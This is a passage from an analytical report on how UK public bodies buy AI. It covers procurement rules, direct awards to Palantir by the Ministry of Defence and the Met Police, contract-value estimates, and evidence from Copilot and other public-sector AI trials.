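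This is a good argument against depending on a single supplier for an essential service, but a weaker one for preferring British companies in general. If a British company's product runs on an American model, a decision in Washington could stop it working too. Arondite's project deals with the problem more directly, because the armed forces could switch to a different model. It also makes little difference to national security whether KPMG or an American consultancy trains civil servants in leadership.

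### The case against preferring British suppliers

The simplest objection to favouring British firms is that the best or cheapest supplier may be foreign. If a department chooses a British company with a worse product, taxpayers get less for their money and people who rely on the service get a worse one. The CMA thinks supporting young companies can be worthwhile but accepts that it may mean higher prices or lower quality in the short term. It wants ministers to be open about this trade-off and to decide in advance when support for a company should end.

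Some markets have almost no British suppliers for the government to prefer. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each have 30% to 40% of the UK market for basic cloud infrastructure, according to the CMA, and Britain has no comparable company. The government accounts for only about 5% of demand, so it would struggle to create a large British rival through its own purchases. It could still make switching suppliers easier, which would reduce lock-in whatever the suppliers' nationality.

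Trade agreements also limit how far public bodies can favour British firms. The UK has promised many other countries, including the US and the members of the EU, that their companies can compete fairly for most large public contracts. The Procurement Act calls these companies treaty state suppliers and forbids buyers from discriminating against them, so a department cannot reject an American bid for an ordinary contract just because it is American.

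Buyers can exclude a company that threatens national security, but this power applies to British and foreign suppliers alike, according to *UK public procurement*, a guide by the law firm TLT. Buyers should first give the supplier a chance to respond, and some need a minister's approval.

That is why the exemption in PPN 025 is so important to the policy. It lets a department avoid the normal rules for a whole contract without showing that a particular company is dangerous. The government says the guidance is consistent with its trade agreements. But the less a purchase has to do with security, the harder the exemption is to justify. It would be easier to defend for a military AI system than for software that sorts a council's letters.

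The new social value rules could raise similar problems. Totis Kotsonis, a procurement and trade specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026), considers them well-intentioned but warns that departments will have to apply them consistently with the UK's international commitments. For example, any willing bidder can meet a requirement to create apprenticeships, but requiring existing British offices could unfairly favour domestic companies.

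Other governments can adopt the same policy against British companies. The EU is considering its own measures to favour European technology. techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) argues that the EU risks using nationality as a substitute for trust, and estimates that shutting Britain out could cost the UK economy up to £22.34 billion over five years. That figure needs some caution because it is the top of the estimate and techUK is the technology industry's trade body. Companies that hope to grow by exporting do face this risk. Arondite, one of the first winners of the Sovereign AI scheme, plans to open its first foreign office in Oslo, where a Norwegian rule in favour of local suppliers could make it harder to win work.

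## How much is awarded without competition?

Nobody has published the share of the £1.59 billion that public bodies awarded without competition. The closest figure comes from the Good Law Project, a campaign group that also brings legal cases. In November 2026 it reported that public bodies had signed more than 280 AI contracts, worth more than £500 million in total, without a competitive process since Labour came to power in July 2024. The civil service training award alone could account for most of that money.

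### How buyers choose a supplier

A public body can buy AI in four main ways.

| Route | What the buyer does | Who can compete |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Advertises the contract and compares the bids | Any eligible supplier |
| Call-off from a framework | Holds a mini-competition, or picks a supplier under the framework's rules | Only suppliers on the framework |
| Direct award | Picks a supplier and publishes its legal reason | Nobody |
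| Purchase below the legal threshold | Follows lighter rules | The buyer decides |

Officials have long used "direct award" to mean both a contract awarded without competition outside a framework and a call-off made without a mini-competition within one. Under the new Act, such a call-off is an "award without competition", according to the Government Commercial Agency's *Procurement essentials*. A direct award outside a framework has to pass much stricter tests.

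Section 45 of the *Procurement Act 2023* allows a call-off without competition if the framework has only one supplier, or if it sets out the core terms of the contract and an objective way of choosing between suppliers, such as the lowest price in a catalogue. The Government Commercial Agency's *Buy through direct award* warns that picking a supplier directly may not suit large or complex needs.

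Suppliers normally win places on a framework before a buyer writes its requirements, so winning a place is weak evidence that a supplier would offer the best price for a particular job.

### The thresholds

The full rules apply only to contracts at or above certain values. *PPN 023* (2025), a government policy note, lists the thresholds for purchases that began on or after 1 January 2026. These are the main ones:

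| Type of contract | Threshold, including VAT |
|---|---:|
| Goods and services for central government | £135,018 |
| Goods and services for councils, universities and other bodies | £207,720 |
| Defence and security goods and services | £415,440 |
| "Light touch" services, such as some social care | £663,540 |
| Building works and most concessions | £5,193,000 |

The government revises most procurement thresholds every two years to follow exchange rates and meet its commitments under a World Trade Organization agreement. The threshold for central government, which for this purpose includes NHS trusts, fell from £139,688 to £135,018 including VAT, or £112,515 without it, according to LUPC's *New financial thresholds from 1 January 2026*. A department can therefore buy a small AI pilot without advertising it nationally, but not much more.

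### When the law allows a direct award

Above the threshold, competition is the default. The UK government's guidance on direct awards, updated in March 2026, explains the exceptions:

| Ground | When a buyer can use it |
|---|---|
| Prototype | It wants to develop or test something new and is not yet buying it in quantity |
| Single supplier | Only one supplier has the necessary rights or technical ability, and there is no reasonable alternative (a unique work of art also qualifies) |
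| Compatibility | Changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties with something it already has |
| Planned repeat purchase | It held a competition for the original contract, generally within the past five years, and announced then that it might buy more |
| Commodities | It is buying goods such as fuel on a commodity market |
| Insolvency | A supplier's insolvency offers particularly good terms |
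| Extreme urgency | It did not cause the emergency, could not have foreseen it, and has no time for a competition |
| User choice | The law gives a person a say in who provides their care |
| Defence and security | It needs transport for forces abroad, certain changes to existing defence contracts, or a purchase that keeps the armed forces effective |
| Protecting life or public order | Ministers have made special regulations |
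| Failed competition | It advertised the contract but received no suitable bids |

Software buyers often have to ask whether only one supplier can do the work. For example, only the company that owns a program may be able to fix its bugs. But nearly every software company has exclusive rights to its own product, so buyers also have to consider whether a different product could reasonably do the job.

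Even when a direct award is legal, the guidance allows buyers to hold an informal competition first. A department in a hurry could email a few companies and compare their prices. A contract awarded without a formal competition may therefore have had an informal one that the public data might not show.

### How many AI contracts come through frameworks?

Just over a third of the AI contracts in Tussell's tracker came through a framework, Piggott reports, compared with roughly a quarter of contracts across the public sector. That is about 750 of the 2,224 contracts since 2018. The five frameworks with the most AI business by value are:

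| Framework | AI call-offs since 2018 |
|---|---:|
| Servers, Storage & Solutions National Agreement | £176 million |
| Digital Capability for Health 2 | £160 million |
| G-Cloud 14, lots 1 to 3 | £107 million |
| Big Data & Analytics | £92 million |
| G-Cloud 12 | £79 million |

Together they account for £614 million, about 12% of the tracker's total value. The first may owe its place entirely to Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

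Piggott concludes that public bodies use frameworks more often for AI than for other purchases. The same may be true of technology in general, because frameworks such as G-Cloud exist for buying it. A comparison with other IT contracts would show whether AI is unusual.

Tussell does not report how many of these call-offs involved a mini-competition. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because call-offs without one could add anything from a handful to several hundred contracts to the total awarded without competition. Older call-offs are particularly hard to check because buyers did not have to publish an award notice for each one until the new Act, according to the UK government's guidance on frameworks.

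### The Good Law Project's £500 million

The Good Law Project used data from Sell to State, a procurement intelligence firm. The firm found at least 280 contracts awarded without competition and another 42 awarded with only limited competition. It searched contract descriptions for terms such as "AI" and "LLM" (large language model) and for the names of models such as ChatGPT. It left out call-offs (contracts awarded under existing framework agreements).

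The Good Law Project calls the result conservative, which is fair as far as missing contracts are concerned. The search missed two large direct awards to Palantir: the Ministry of Defence's £240.6 million agreement and a £20 million contract with the National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's electricity system. Adding them would bring the total to more than £760 million.

But the search can also overstate the value, as Tussell's can. The largest contract in Sell to State's data is the Cabinet Office's training award to KPMG and EY. The Good Law Project does not give the contract's recorded value, which could be £380 million excluding VAT or £456 million including it.

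| Recorded value of the training award | Share of £500 million | Left for the other contracts | Average of about 280 others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| £380 million | 76% | £120 million | £430,000 |
| £456 million | 91% | £44 million | £160,000 |

The total is "more than" £500 million, so the real shares could be slightly lower. The training award may also have been one of the 42 with limited competition, and so not part of the £500 million. If it is included, the other contracts are mostly small, with the Ministry of Defence's £12 million contract with Adarga among the larger ones.

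According to the Good Law Project, the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data. It blames "very high" thresholds of up to £5,193,000, and concludes that public bodies have awarded contracts worth millions of pounds without needing to hold a competition. That is misleading for AI, because the £5,193,000 threshold applies to building works and concessions. Councils normally have to follow the full procurement rules for software contracts worth £207,720 or more, and government departments for those worth £135,018 or more.

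If thresholds do explain the 60%, those 168 contracts (60% of 280) would total about £35 million even at just under £207,720 each, or about 7% of the £500 million. Defence contracts have a higher threshold and could raise that total somewhat. Nearly all the money would therefore be in the other 40%, where buyers needed a legal ground for skipping competition. The Good Law Project does not claim that they lacked one, but it reports that the Cabinet Office failed to explain why public bodies were awarding so many AI contracts this way.

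Tussell's tracker has 1,074 contracts from January 2025 to October 2026, and about 170 more if half of those from 2024 came after the election. Sell to State's 280 would be between a fifth and a quarter of the combined total. This share is approximate because the two firms use different keywords, and it leaves out every call-off without a mini-competition.

### The Ministry of Defence and Palantir

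The Ministry of Defence was already a Palantir customer when it made its £240.6 million direct award. Stotles' *What Palantir reveals about supplier footprint in UK government* (2026) lists an earlier agreement from December 2022, worth £75.2 million. *Land and Expand*, a post on the legal blog emptycity, points out that the ministry had not advertised that three-year contract either. In September 2025 the ministry announced a partnership with Palantir, which it said could unlock opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years.

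The ministry published its plan for the new agreement on 17 December 2025. In its transparency notice, *UK5* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), it gave two legal grounds for awarding the agreement without competition. The first was that only one supplier could provide the services for technical reasons, and the second was that they had to be compatible with existing services. The ministry's data analysis runs on Palantir's architecture, which only Palantir can license and fully support. Changing supplier would mean rebuilding the system, getting new security approvals and retraining staff. The ministry argued that this would be expensive, disrupt military operations and planning, and make it harder to work with NATO allies that use Palantir's systems.

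The ministry published its transparency notice on 17 December, the date that the award notice on Find a Tender gives for the decision. The UK government recommends publishing a transparency notice as soon as a buyer decides on a direct award. Anyone who wanted to object before the ministry signed then had a standstill period of eight working days, including Christmas Eve. The ministry signed on 30 December, the day the period ended. It could have made the decision earlier or allowed more time for objections, since the agreement did not start until 1 April 2026, three months later.

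The Ministry of Defence also gave inconsistent reasons. In the later contract details notice, it selected a different ground, which covers certain changes to existing defence contracts, and referred readers to the transparency notice, where that ground does not appear. According to the official guidance, the ground is meant for contracts that were originally awarded through competition. It fits this agreement poorly, because the ministry never advertised the earlier one. The ministry may have chosen the wrong option on the form.

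Ministers have kept to the original explanation. Luke Pollard, the defence minister, told MPs in March 2026 that the ministry needed to maintain critical capabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). He also said that the defence secretary made the decision and that no ministers or former officials with earlier links to Palantir took part (UK Defence Journal, *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*).

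The compatibility argument is believable, because replacing software that the armed forces use in live operations is risky. The claim that there was no reasonable alternative is harder to assess. The ministry described what it needed in terms of Palantir's own architecture, which no rival could supply, and gave no figure for the cost of switching. The price of staying has risen from an average of £25 million a year under the 2022 agreement to £80 million under the new one. The ministry may be getting much more for its money, but the notices do not contain enough detail to tell.

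### The Metropolitan Police contract that City Hall refused

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, also wanted to expand its use of Palantir. It bought a three-month pilot through G-Cloud 14 to look for misconduct among its own staff, then extended it for another three months. Stotles lists a £490,000 contract between the Met and Palantir called Unified Data Platform Phase 1, which may be this pilot. That is just below £500,000, the most the Met can spend without approval from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC).

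The next contract was about a hundred times larger. It would have cost £25.3 million in 2026–27 and £24.8 million in an optional second year, according to the legal news site Local Government Lawyer. The system would have connected the Met's separate databases and automated much of its intelligence analysis.

The Met used a framework called BOS 2. *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (Jukes, 2026), a public letter from the Met's deputy commissioner to the deputy mayor for policing, describes the four routes the Met considered: a direct award with no market research, a "desk-based assessment" of suppliers on a framework, a full competition within a framework, and an open competition. The Met chose the desk-based assessment, in which officials compared the framework suppliers' services with the Met's requirements and found only Palantir's suitable.

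The Met's executive committee endorsed the approach on 31 March 2026. Ten days later, on 10 April, it approved a contract with Palantir on the condition that it cost between £15 million and £25 million. A MOPAC representative attended both meetings and raised concerns about the speed at the second one. Over the following weeks, MOPAC sent the Met 49 questions. The Met had already sent MOPAC a 21-page note, and it replied with a 16-page one.

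On 21 May, the deputy mayor, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, refused to approve the contract. City Hall gave several reasons:

- The Met had seriously considered only Palantir and could not show that it had tested the market properly.
- It had not submitted its procurement strategy for approval, which Comer-Schwartz called a "clear and serious breach" of the required procedure.
- It had "not ensured, or demonstrated, value for money", in the words of her letter, quoted in the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026).
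- After negotiations, the annual price had ended up at the top of the expected range, and MOPAC doubted that the Met could afford both years without harming other budgets (Morningstar's *London mayor Sadiq Khan blocks GBP50 million Met Police deal with Palantir*).

Jukes rejected most of this. He wrote that the Met had taken legal advice throughout, and that the dispute was about MOPAC's internal approval rules, not a breach of the law. The Met had sent MOPAC its proposal on 2 April and believed both sides had agreed to move quickly. He also pointed out that the Met routinely uses frameworks for energy, software and police cars.

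His best argument was financial. The Met expected the system to save £75.5 million over two years, about £25 million more than it cost. Jukes warned that without it, the force would have to cut about 500 frontline jobs instead of back-office ones.

But by the Met's own projections, nearly all the benefit would come in the second year:

| | Expected savings | Contract cost | Net saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
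| 2026–27 | £27.3 million | £25.3 million | £2.0 million |
| 2027–28 | £48.2 million | £24.8 million | £23.4 million |
| **Total** | **£75.5 million** | **£50.1 million** | **£25.4 million** |

The second year was optional, and MOPAC was not convinced that the Met could afford it. The Met could have left after a year, but it would have lost almost all of the projected gain, which weakens Jukes's claim that a one-year contract with an option protected the Met from lock-in.

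### Palantir's legal challenge

A spokesperson for the mayor, Sadiq Khan, made the refusal much harder to defend by saying that Khan was concerned about using public money to support firms that "act contrary to London's values". Palantir's UK chief executive, Louis Mosley, accused Khan of playing politics, and its lawyers sent MOPAC a formal warning in June (Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract*). In July the company argued in court that MOPAC had wrongly taken its "values and ethics" into account (Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’*, 2026).

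The High Court was due to hear the full case in January 2027, and Khan faced a search of his texts and emails, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Mayor of London will have text messages and emails searched*. The two sides settled on 14 October 2026, and both withdrew their allegations (Koopman 2026, *Khan climbdown*).

In a joint statement with Palantir, MOPAC said that its decision "was not based on Palantir's values or ethics" and accepted that reports of the spokesperson's remark could have given the wrong impression. MOPAC stood by its other reasons. Palantir did not get the contract but can bid when the Met tries again to award it. The dispute reportedly cost taxpayers up to £3.3 million (Prinsley, 2026, *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’*).

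Because the dispute was settled, no judge decided whether the refusal was lawful. The London Assembly, which holds the mayor to account, has since argued that ethics should count in major contracts involving sensitive data. A buyer that wants to consider ethics would be less open to legal challenge if it published its ethical criteria before choosing a supplier and applied them to every bidder.

### Is it worth skipping competition?

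The most obvious advantage of awarding a contract without competition is speed. The Met chose Palantir in ten days. Jukes hoped that the Met and MOPAC could complete a new purchase in three months, but in October, almost five months after the refusal, the contract was still open to bidders. A delay like this matters if the software works as well as the buyer expects.

Urgency legally justifies a direct award only if the buyer could not have foreseen the emergency, and the Met had known about its budget gap for months. It could move so fast only because it was using a framework.

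Competition can also waste effort when only one company can do the work, because its rivals would spend money on bids they could not win. The Government Commercial Function's *Using Your Procurement as an Enabler for Future Direct Awards* (2026), a discussion paper, makes a similar case for planned repeat purchases. A public body that has bought a successful AI tool through a competition could use the same technology for another problem without running another competition. It must announce this possibility in the original tender, so that competitors know they are also bidding for a chance at later work. The paper warns buyers not to use this method to make up for late or poor decisions.

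Competition has a clear advantage on price, because without rival bids a buyer has little to compare a quote with, and the supplier may know it is the only candidate. The Met's price rose to the top of its range during negotiations. Jukes considered it competitive, but he relied on commercially sensitive information, so outsiders cannot check his judgment.

Lock-in is a more serious problem, because one contract awarded without competition can justify the next. The ministry bought Palantir's software in 2022 without advertising the contract and built its systems on it, which later made Palantir the only practical choice. A competition in 2025 might have come too late to change that. The ministry had a better opportunity before or during the first contract, when it could have required data formats and interfaces that made switching easier.

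Stotles points out that small pilots can lead to larger contracts in the same way, and lists Palantir contracts worth £375,000 with the Financial Conduct Authority and £500,000 with Coventry City Council. It is sensible to try software before making a large commitment, but if only one company gets a pilot, only that company can show results when the buyer decides what to do next. Paying two companies to run small trials would cost more at first but leave the buyer with a real choice.

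Direct awards also leave less for outsiders to examine. In an open competition, the buyer publishes its requirements in advance, and rivals have a strong incentive to spot unfair ones. Stotles notes that a direct award leaves no such record. Duncan McCann of the Good Law Project argues that awarding AI contracts without competition also puts people's privacy at risk. That does not really follow, since a company with poor privacy standards could win a competition too. Privacy depends more on the contract's terms and whether anybody enforces them.

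### What buyers have to publish afterwards

The Procurement Act requires more information after the award, which is meant to make up for some of this lost scrutiny. Buyers must list performance indicators for their larger contracts and publish contract performance notices, which record how the supplier scored and any serious failures, according to the UK government. The duty to publish these notices began on 1 January 2026 (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*).

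The indicators can be too vague to be useful. For its Palantir agreement, the Ministry of Defence lists measures for platform availability, technical support, meeting deadlines and social value, with reports every three months. But it refers to "the terms specified within the contract" instead of giving any targets, so a reader cannot tell whether Palantir has to keep the system running 95% or 99.9% of the time.

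The contract should contain the targets. Buyers can remove commercially sensitive information from a contract above £5 million before publishing it if there is an overriding public interest in withholding that information, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway. The ministry says in its notice that it will provide a redacted copy on request after 90 days, which is less convenient than publishing one.

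Redactions can also hide most of a published contract. When NHS England published its contract with Palantir under the older rules, it blacked out 417 of the 586 pages (71%), including important sections on the handling of patient data, according to a BMJ report cited by Stotles.

Most of the contracts in Sell to State's data are probably too small for any of these extra duties to apply. The ministry's Palantir agreement is large enough, but the new duty to publish payments doesn't cover it because the ministry began the purchase a few months too early.

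## What is the buying meant to achieve, and what has it achieved?

The government estimates that digital technology, much of it AI, could eventually be worth up to £45 billion a year to the public sector. The best-known result so far is a much more modest saving of 26 minutes a day, the average estimated by civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot. Neither figure comes from the contracts in Tussell's tracker, and those contracts are hard to connect to any measured result.

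### The Action Plan

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. He advised public services to look for promising uses of AI, test them quickly, and spread the ones that worked. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to send AI teams into every department, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*.

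The plan also had aims beyond public services, such as increasing Britain's computing power and strengthening its AI industry. A supercomputer for university researchers could succeed without saving any department money, while a tool for sorting benefit claims fails if claims take as long as before. The tracker's total includes both kinds of purchase, so no single measure of success would suit it.

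### Where the £45 billion comes from

The £45 billion estimate appeared in the same month, in DSIT's *State of digital government review*. In a September 2025 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan described it as "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" that the public sector could achieve by fully digitising its services.

Not all of that would be cash. If software lets a caseworker finish twelve cases a day instead of ten, the public gets a better service, but the department's budget stays the same unless it employs fewer caseworkers.

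Narayan put the £45 billion at 4–7% of public sector spending, a wide range for a single amount. It is 4% of about £1.1 trillion but 7% of about £640 billion. DSIT may have used two definitions of spending, one of which leaves out items such as state pensions and debt interest. Or £45 billion may be the top of a range of possible savings, with the bottom at about £26 billion.

In May 2026, Baroness Lloyd said that up to £36 billion would come from "simplifying and automating delivery", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). She added that early analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, a former government technology unit, found that AI could reduce "baseline spend" by 31%, but she did not define the baseline. If officials derived the £36 billion from the 31%, the baseline would be about £116 billion.

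The government has not said how much of the £45 billion would come from AI. AI could account for at most about 80%, and probably less, because some of that share doesn't require it. For example, a department can simplify a form by deleting questions, and ordinary software can send a renewal reminder. The other £9 billion or so comes from changes such as moving services online and reducing fraud, where AI might help too.

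Lloyd called the £45 billion "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving". Departments have committed to saving much less. The UK government's *Efficiency delivery plans* add up to £13.8 billion a year by 2028–29, or 4.0% of the £348 billion in departmental budgets they cover. The plans include savings of every kind, from staff cuts to cheaper offices, but leave out any that councils might make.

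According to the UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans*, DSIT reviewed the digital and AI parts of the plans and judged them credible overall, provided that departments keep investing in digital technology. That condition matters because a department under financial pressure can easily postpone replacing an old computer system, even if its future savings depend on it.

### The Budget's two civil service funds

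The Autumn Budget of October 2026 included new money for AI in the civil service. Piggott lists £50 million for a Civil Service AI Transformation Fund and £35 million to set up GovAI, which will help departments develop and buy AI.

The £50 million fund is worth about £96 for each of the 520,440 civil servants counted in the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026). The fund could pay for some useful projects but would not replace many old computer systems. Together the two funds equal about 5% of the £1.59 billion.

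*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. It includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. Another £165 million is for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for a laboratory, according to *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026).

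The security money could lead to many more AI contracts. For example, a new £70 million centre will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million will go towards a National Cyber Shield. If Tussell counts these purchases, its totals could rise from 2027 even if ordinary public services buy no more AI.

HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) leaves the government's longer-term plans to a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review, due in 2027. The review will probably affect AI buying more than either fund, because departments pay for most of their technology from their main budgets.

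### Did government policy cause the record?

The Budget cannot have caused any of the £1.59 billion of awards, because Tussell's data ends on 12 October, twelve days before the Treasury announced its AI package and sixteen days before the Budget.

The Action Plan could have contributed. Piggott's yearly counts show faster growth in 2025 than in the three years before it:

| Year | AI contracts | Change from previous year |
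|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 28 | – |
| 2019 | 66 | +136% |
| 2020 | 85 | +29% |
| 2021 | 155 | +82% |
| 2022 | 220 | +42% |
| 2023 | 258 | +17% |
| 2024 | 338 | +31% |
| 2025 | 520 | +54% |
| 2026, to 12 October | 554 | +36% at the same daily rate |

But the number of contracts had already grown twelvefold by 2024, before the plan existed. AI tools also improved quickly, and suppliers had good reasons to add AI to their products and mention it in their bids. Public bodies would probably have bought more AI in 2025 and 2026 without encouragement from ministers.

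A change in the law makes the plan's effect even harder to isolate. The Procurement Act took effect about six weeks after the plan came out and required buyers to start publishing notices for individual call-offs, which make up just over a third of the contracts in the tracker. Tussell could therefore have found more AI contracts in 2025 simply because buyers published more notices.

Tussell could test this by counting only contracts awarded outside frameworks. If these also grew unusually fast after January 2025, the new notices would be a less likely explanation. Comparing AI contracts with other IT contracts would also help, since the Act affected both in the same way but the Action Plan was not about other IT.

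The plan explains the record value even less well. Almost half of the £1.59 billion is for general civil service training and the Blackpool data centre. Some smaller awards come directly from government AI programmes, including £2.4 million for AI tutoring research, but that award is only 0.15% of the total.

### What users said about Copilot

The government's most widely quoted evidence comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024. Copilot can summarise meetings, draft emails and search for information inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. About 20,000 civil servants used it and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. In a separate trial, public sector software engineers reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants.

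For someone who works 7.4 hours a day, 26 minutes is about 6% of working time, or nearly 13 days a year. That looks like excellent value. If a licence costs £240 a year and an hour of an employee's time costs £30, the licence would pay for itself by saving eight hours a year, or just over two minutes a day.

The estimate did not convince Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee (PAC), a group of MPs that examines whether public money is well spent. In a March 2026 letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), he asked the Cabinet Office's top official how the "curiously specific" figure of 26 minutes was calculated. He assumed the savings were self-reported and warned that the average might not represent the time people really saved.

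Such an estimate could easily be wrong. If Copilot writes a report in two minutes that would otherwise take an hour, the user remembers saving nearly an hour but may forget the twenty minutes spent checking facts and rewriting sentences. Enthusiastic people are also more likely to volunteer for a trial and to answer questions about it afterwards.

The Civil Service People Survey results are less impressive. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reported that a quarter of those who answered in autumn 2025 said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Copilot users saved an average of more than two hours a week. The two results are compatible because the survey was open to all civil servants, including those who had no Copilot licence or never used AI. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to multiply the Copilot users' 26 minutes by the whole civil service.

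On the optimistic assumption that all 520,440 civil servants saved 26 minutes a day, the time would equal the work of about 30,500 full-time staff. At an assumed cost of £60,000 each, including pensions and other costs, it would be worth £1.8 billion a year, or 4% of the government's £45 billion estimate. Civil servants are only a small part of the public sector workforce, so savings in hospitals, schools and councils could add more. Still, the government would need to change how whole services work to get close to £45 billion.

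### What the Department for Business and Trade measured

The Department for Business and Trade published its own evaluation in August 2025. It had 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024. Most went to volunteers, but the department gave about 30% to randomly chosen staff, which made the group a little less likely to consist only of enthusiasts.

Users liked Copilot, and 72% were satisfied or very satisfied. The department also compared users with non-users on a few common tasks, and these results were much more mixed:

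| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | Faster | Better |
| Writing emails | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | About seven minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

Users had reported saving time on data analysis, but the Excel result suggests they were wrong, at least for the task the department tested.

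The evaluation did not find robust evidence that the time savings were making the department more productive. Measuring productivity was not one of its main aims, and the evaluators collected little data on it. The finding therefore does not prove that Copilot did not work, though news stories often treated it as proof. Output is also hard to measure in a policy department, because there is no obvious way to count good advice to ministers the way a tax office counts completed cases.

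Time savings can also be real without leading to extra work. Someone who saves 26 minutes in six short bursts may use them to read more emails or take a lunch break. Both have some value, but neither frees up money for the Treasury to spend on something else.

Both trials are almost two years old. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the Excel result in particular may no longer hold. A new trial could repeat the tasks with current software and give licences to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. Evaluators could compare the two halves instead of relying on participants' memories of how long tasks used to take.

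### Results from hospitals, benefits and old computer code

The NHS has reported larger time savings than the civil service. In October 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care announced that staff in a Copilot trial had saved an average of 43 minutes a day. More than 30,000 people at 90 NHS organisations took part, but a large sample does not correct for people overestimating the time they save. For patients, a more useful measure would be whether clinics with Copilot saw more people or sent letters sooner.

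In a pilot, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) used AI to repair old computer code and completed nine months of work in four weeks, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Four more public bodies have since joined the pilot, and Defra has started its own programme to update old applications.

That would make the work about ten times faster. The nine months is presumably an estimate of the time programmers would have needed, since there was little reason to do the job twice. But even if the true figure were three months, it would be a big improvement. The improvement is also easier to check than time saved on emails, because the repaired code can be tested.

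Other pilots have less precise results. Early trials of Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations, found a "significant reduction" in processing time. Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital data, also saved time. The government built both tools itself.

In May 2025 the government grouped some of its main projects as the AI Exemplars. They include tools for planning decisions, tax compliance, probation casework and discharging hospital patients, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars*. A year later, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) concluded that departments could find worthwhile uses for AI and pilot them effectively. It said the projects had begun to "demonstrate public value".

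This judgement is encouraging, but it comes from one of the organisations that ran the programme. It would be more convincing with a table listing each project's cost, original target and result, including the projects that missed their targets.

Some pilots have ended without producing a lasting service. In January 2025 The Guardian reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had dropped at least six AI prototypes. They included A-cubed, meant to help jobcentre staff advise people looking for work, and Aigent, meant to speed up disability benefit payments.

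The Action Plan's approach depends on testing many ideas and stopping the ones that don't work, so dropping a prototype isn't necessarily a waste. Stopping after a small trial is much cheaper than stopping after a national launch. But unless somebody publishes what went wrong, other departments can't learn from a failed pilot and may pay to discover the same problem.

### What auditors and MPs have found

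The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023. Only 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each, while 70% were piloting or planning it (Horton, 2024, *AI not widely used in government*). In *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the NAO also criticised the 2021 National AI Strategy for lacking a coherent plan to help the public sector adopt AI.

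Those numbers are too old to describe AI use in 2026. DSIT wrote in its annual report for 2025–26 that several AI tools built inside the department were "now in active use across departments". But the obstacles that the NAO and the PAC identified have changed more slowly.

In *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), the main report by MPs, the Public Accounts Committee warned that poor data and old IT systems could undermine the government's plans. Of the 72 old systems the government considered riskiest, 21 still had no funding for repairs or replacement, according to IET's *UK plans for AI-powered civil service risk collapse*.

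Old systems matter because an AI tool can only use information that it can access and interpret. Suppose a council wants AI to identify families who need extra help. If its housing and school records are in separate databases and half the addresses are out of date, the council first has to correct the records and connect the systems, however good the model is. That work may cost more than the AI.

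DSIT accepted the committee's recommendations but has missed most of its original deadlines. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises the new dates that Emran Mian, the department's top official, gave in May 2026:

| Recommendation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of keeping old systems | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
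| Report on closing the skills gap | March 2026 | Completed in May 2026 |
| Improve how government buys AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Improve digital leadership and reporting | June 2026 | December 2026 |

Mian said the department had needed time to find enough staff and coordinate with other parts of government. The second item had already been delayed once. In December 2025, PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported that the date had moved to May 2026 because officials wanted a stricter system to stop departments from spending the money on something else.

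The delay to the fourth item is less worrying because buyers can already use an AI Dynamic Purchasing System, which is similar to a framework except that new suppliers can join at any time. It has 598 suppliers, and about 85% are small or medium-sized businesses, though being listed doesn't guarantee that small companies win much work.

### How many old systems are there?

The government does not have a complete list of its old systems. In March 2026, DSIT told the PAC that it had not asked every public body for information and that some of those it asked had not replied, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The list also excludes the Ministry of Defence, whose systems are secret. DSIT asked the committee to keep the list confidential to avoid helping hackers.

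The committee wanted DSIT to identify the most important old systems within six months. DSIT refused because it was still working out how many there were. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), Clifton-Brown replied in April that DSIT already had enough information to start. He has a good point, since DSIT can deal with the most urgent systems it knows about before it has counted them all. DSIT plans to publish a Technology Modernisation Action Plan later in 2026 and to collect more of the data automatically.

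If Defra's result can be repeated elsewhere, AI could help remove one of the main obstacles to its own use. Departments would still have to test the repaired systems and clean up their data.

### Skills

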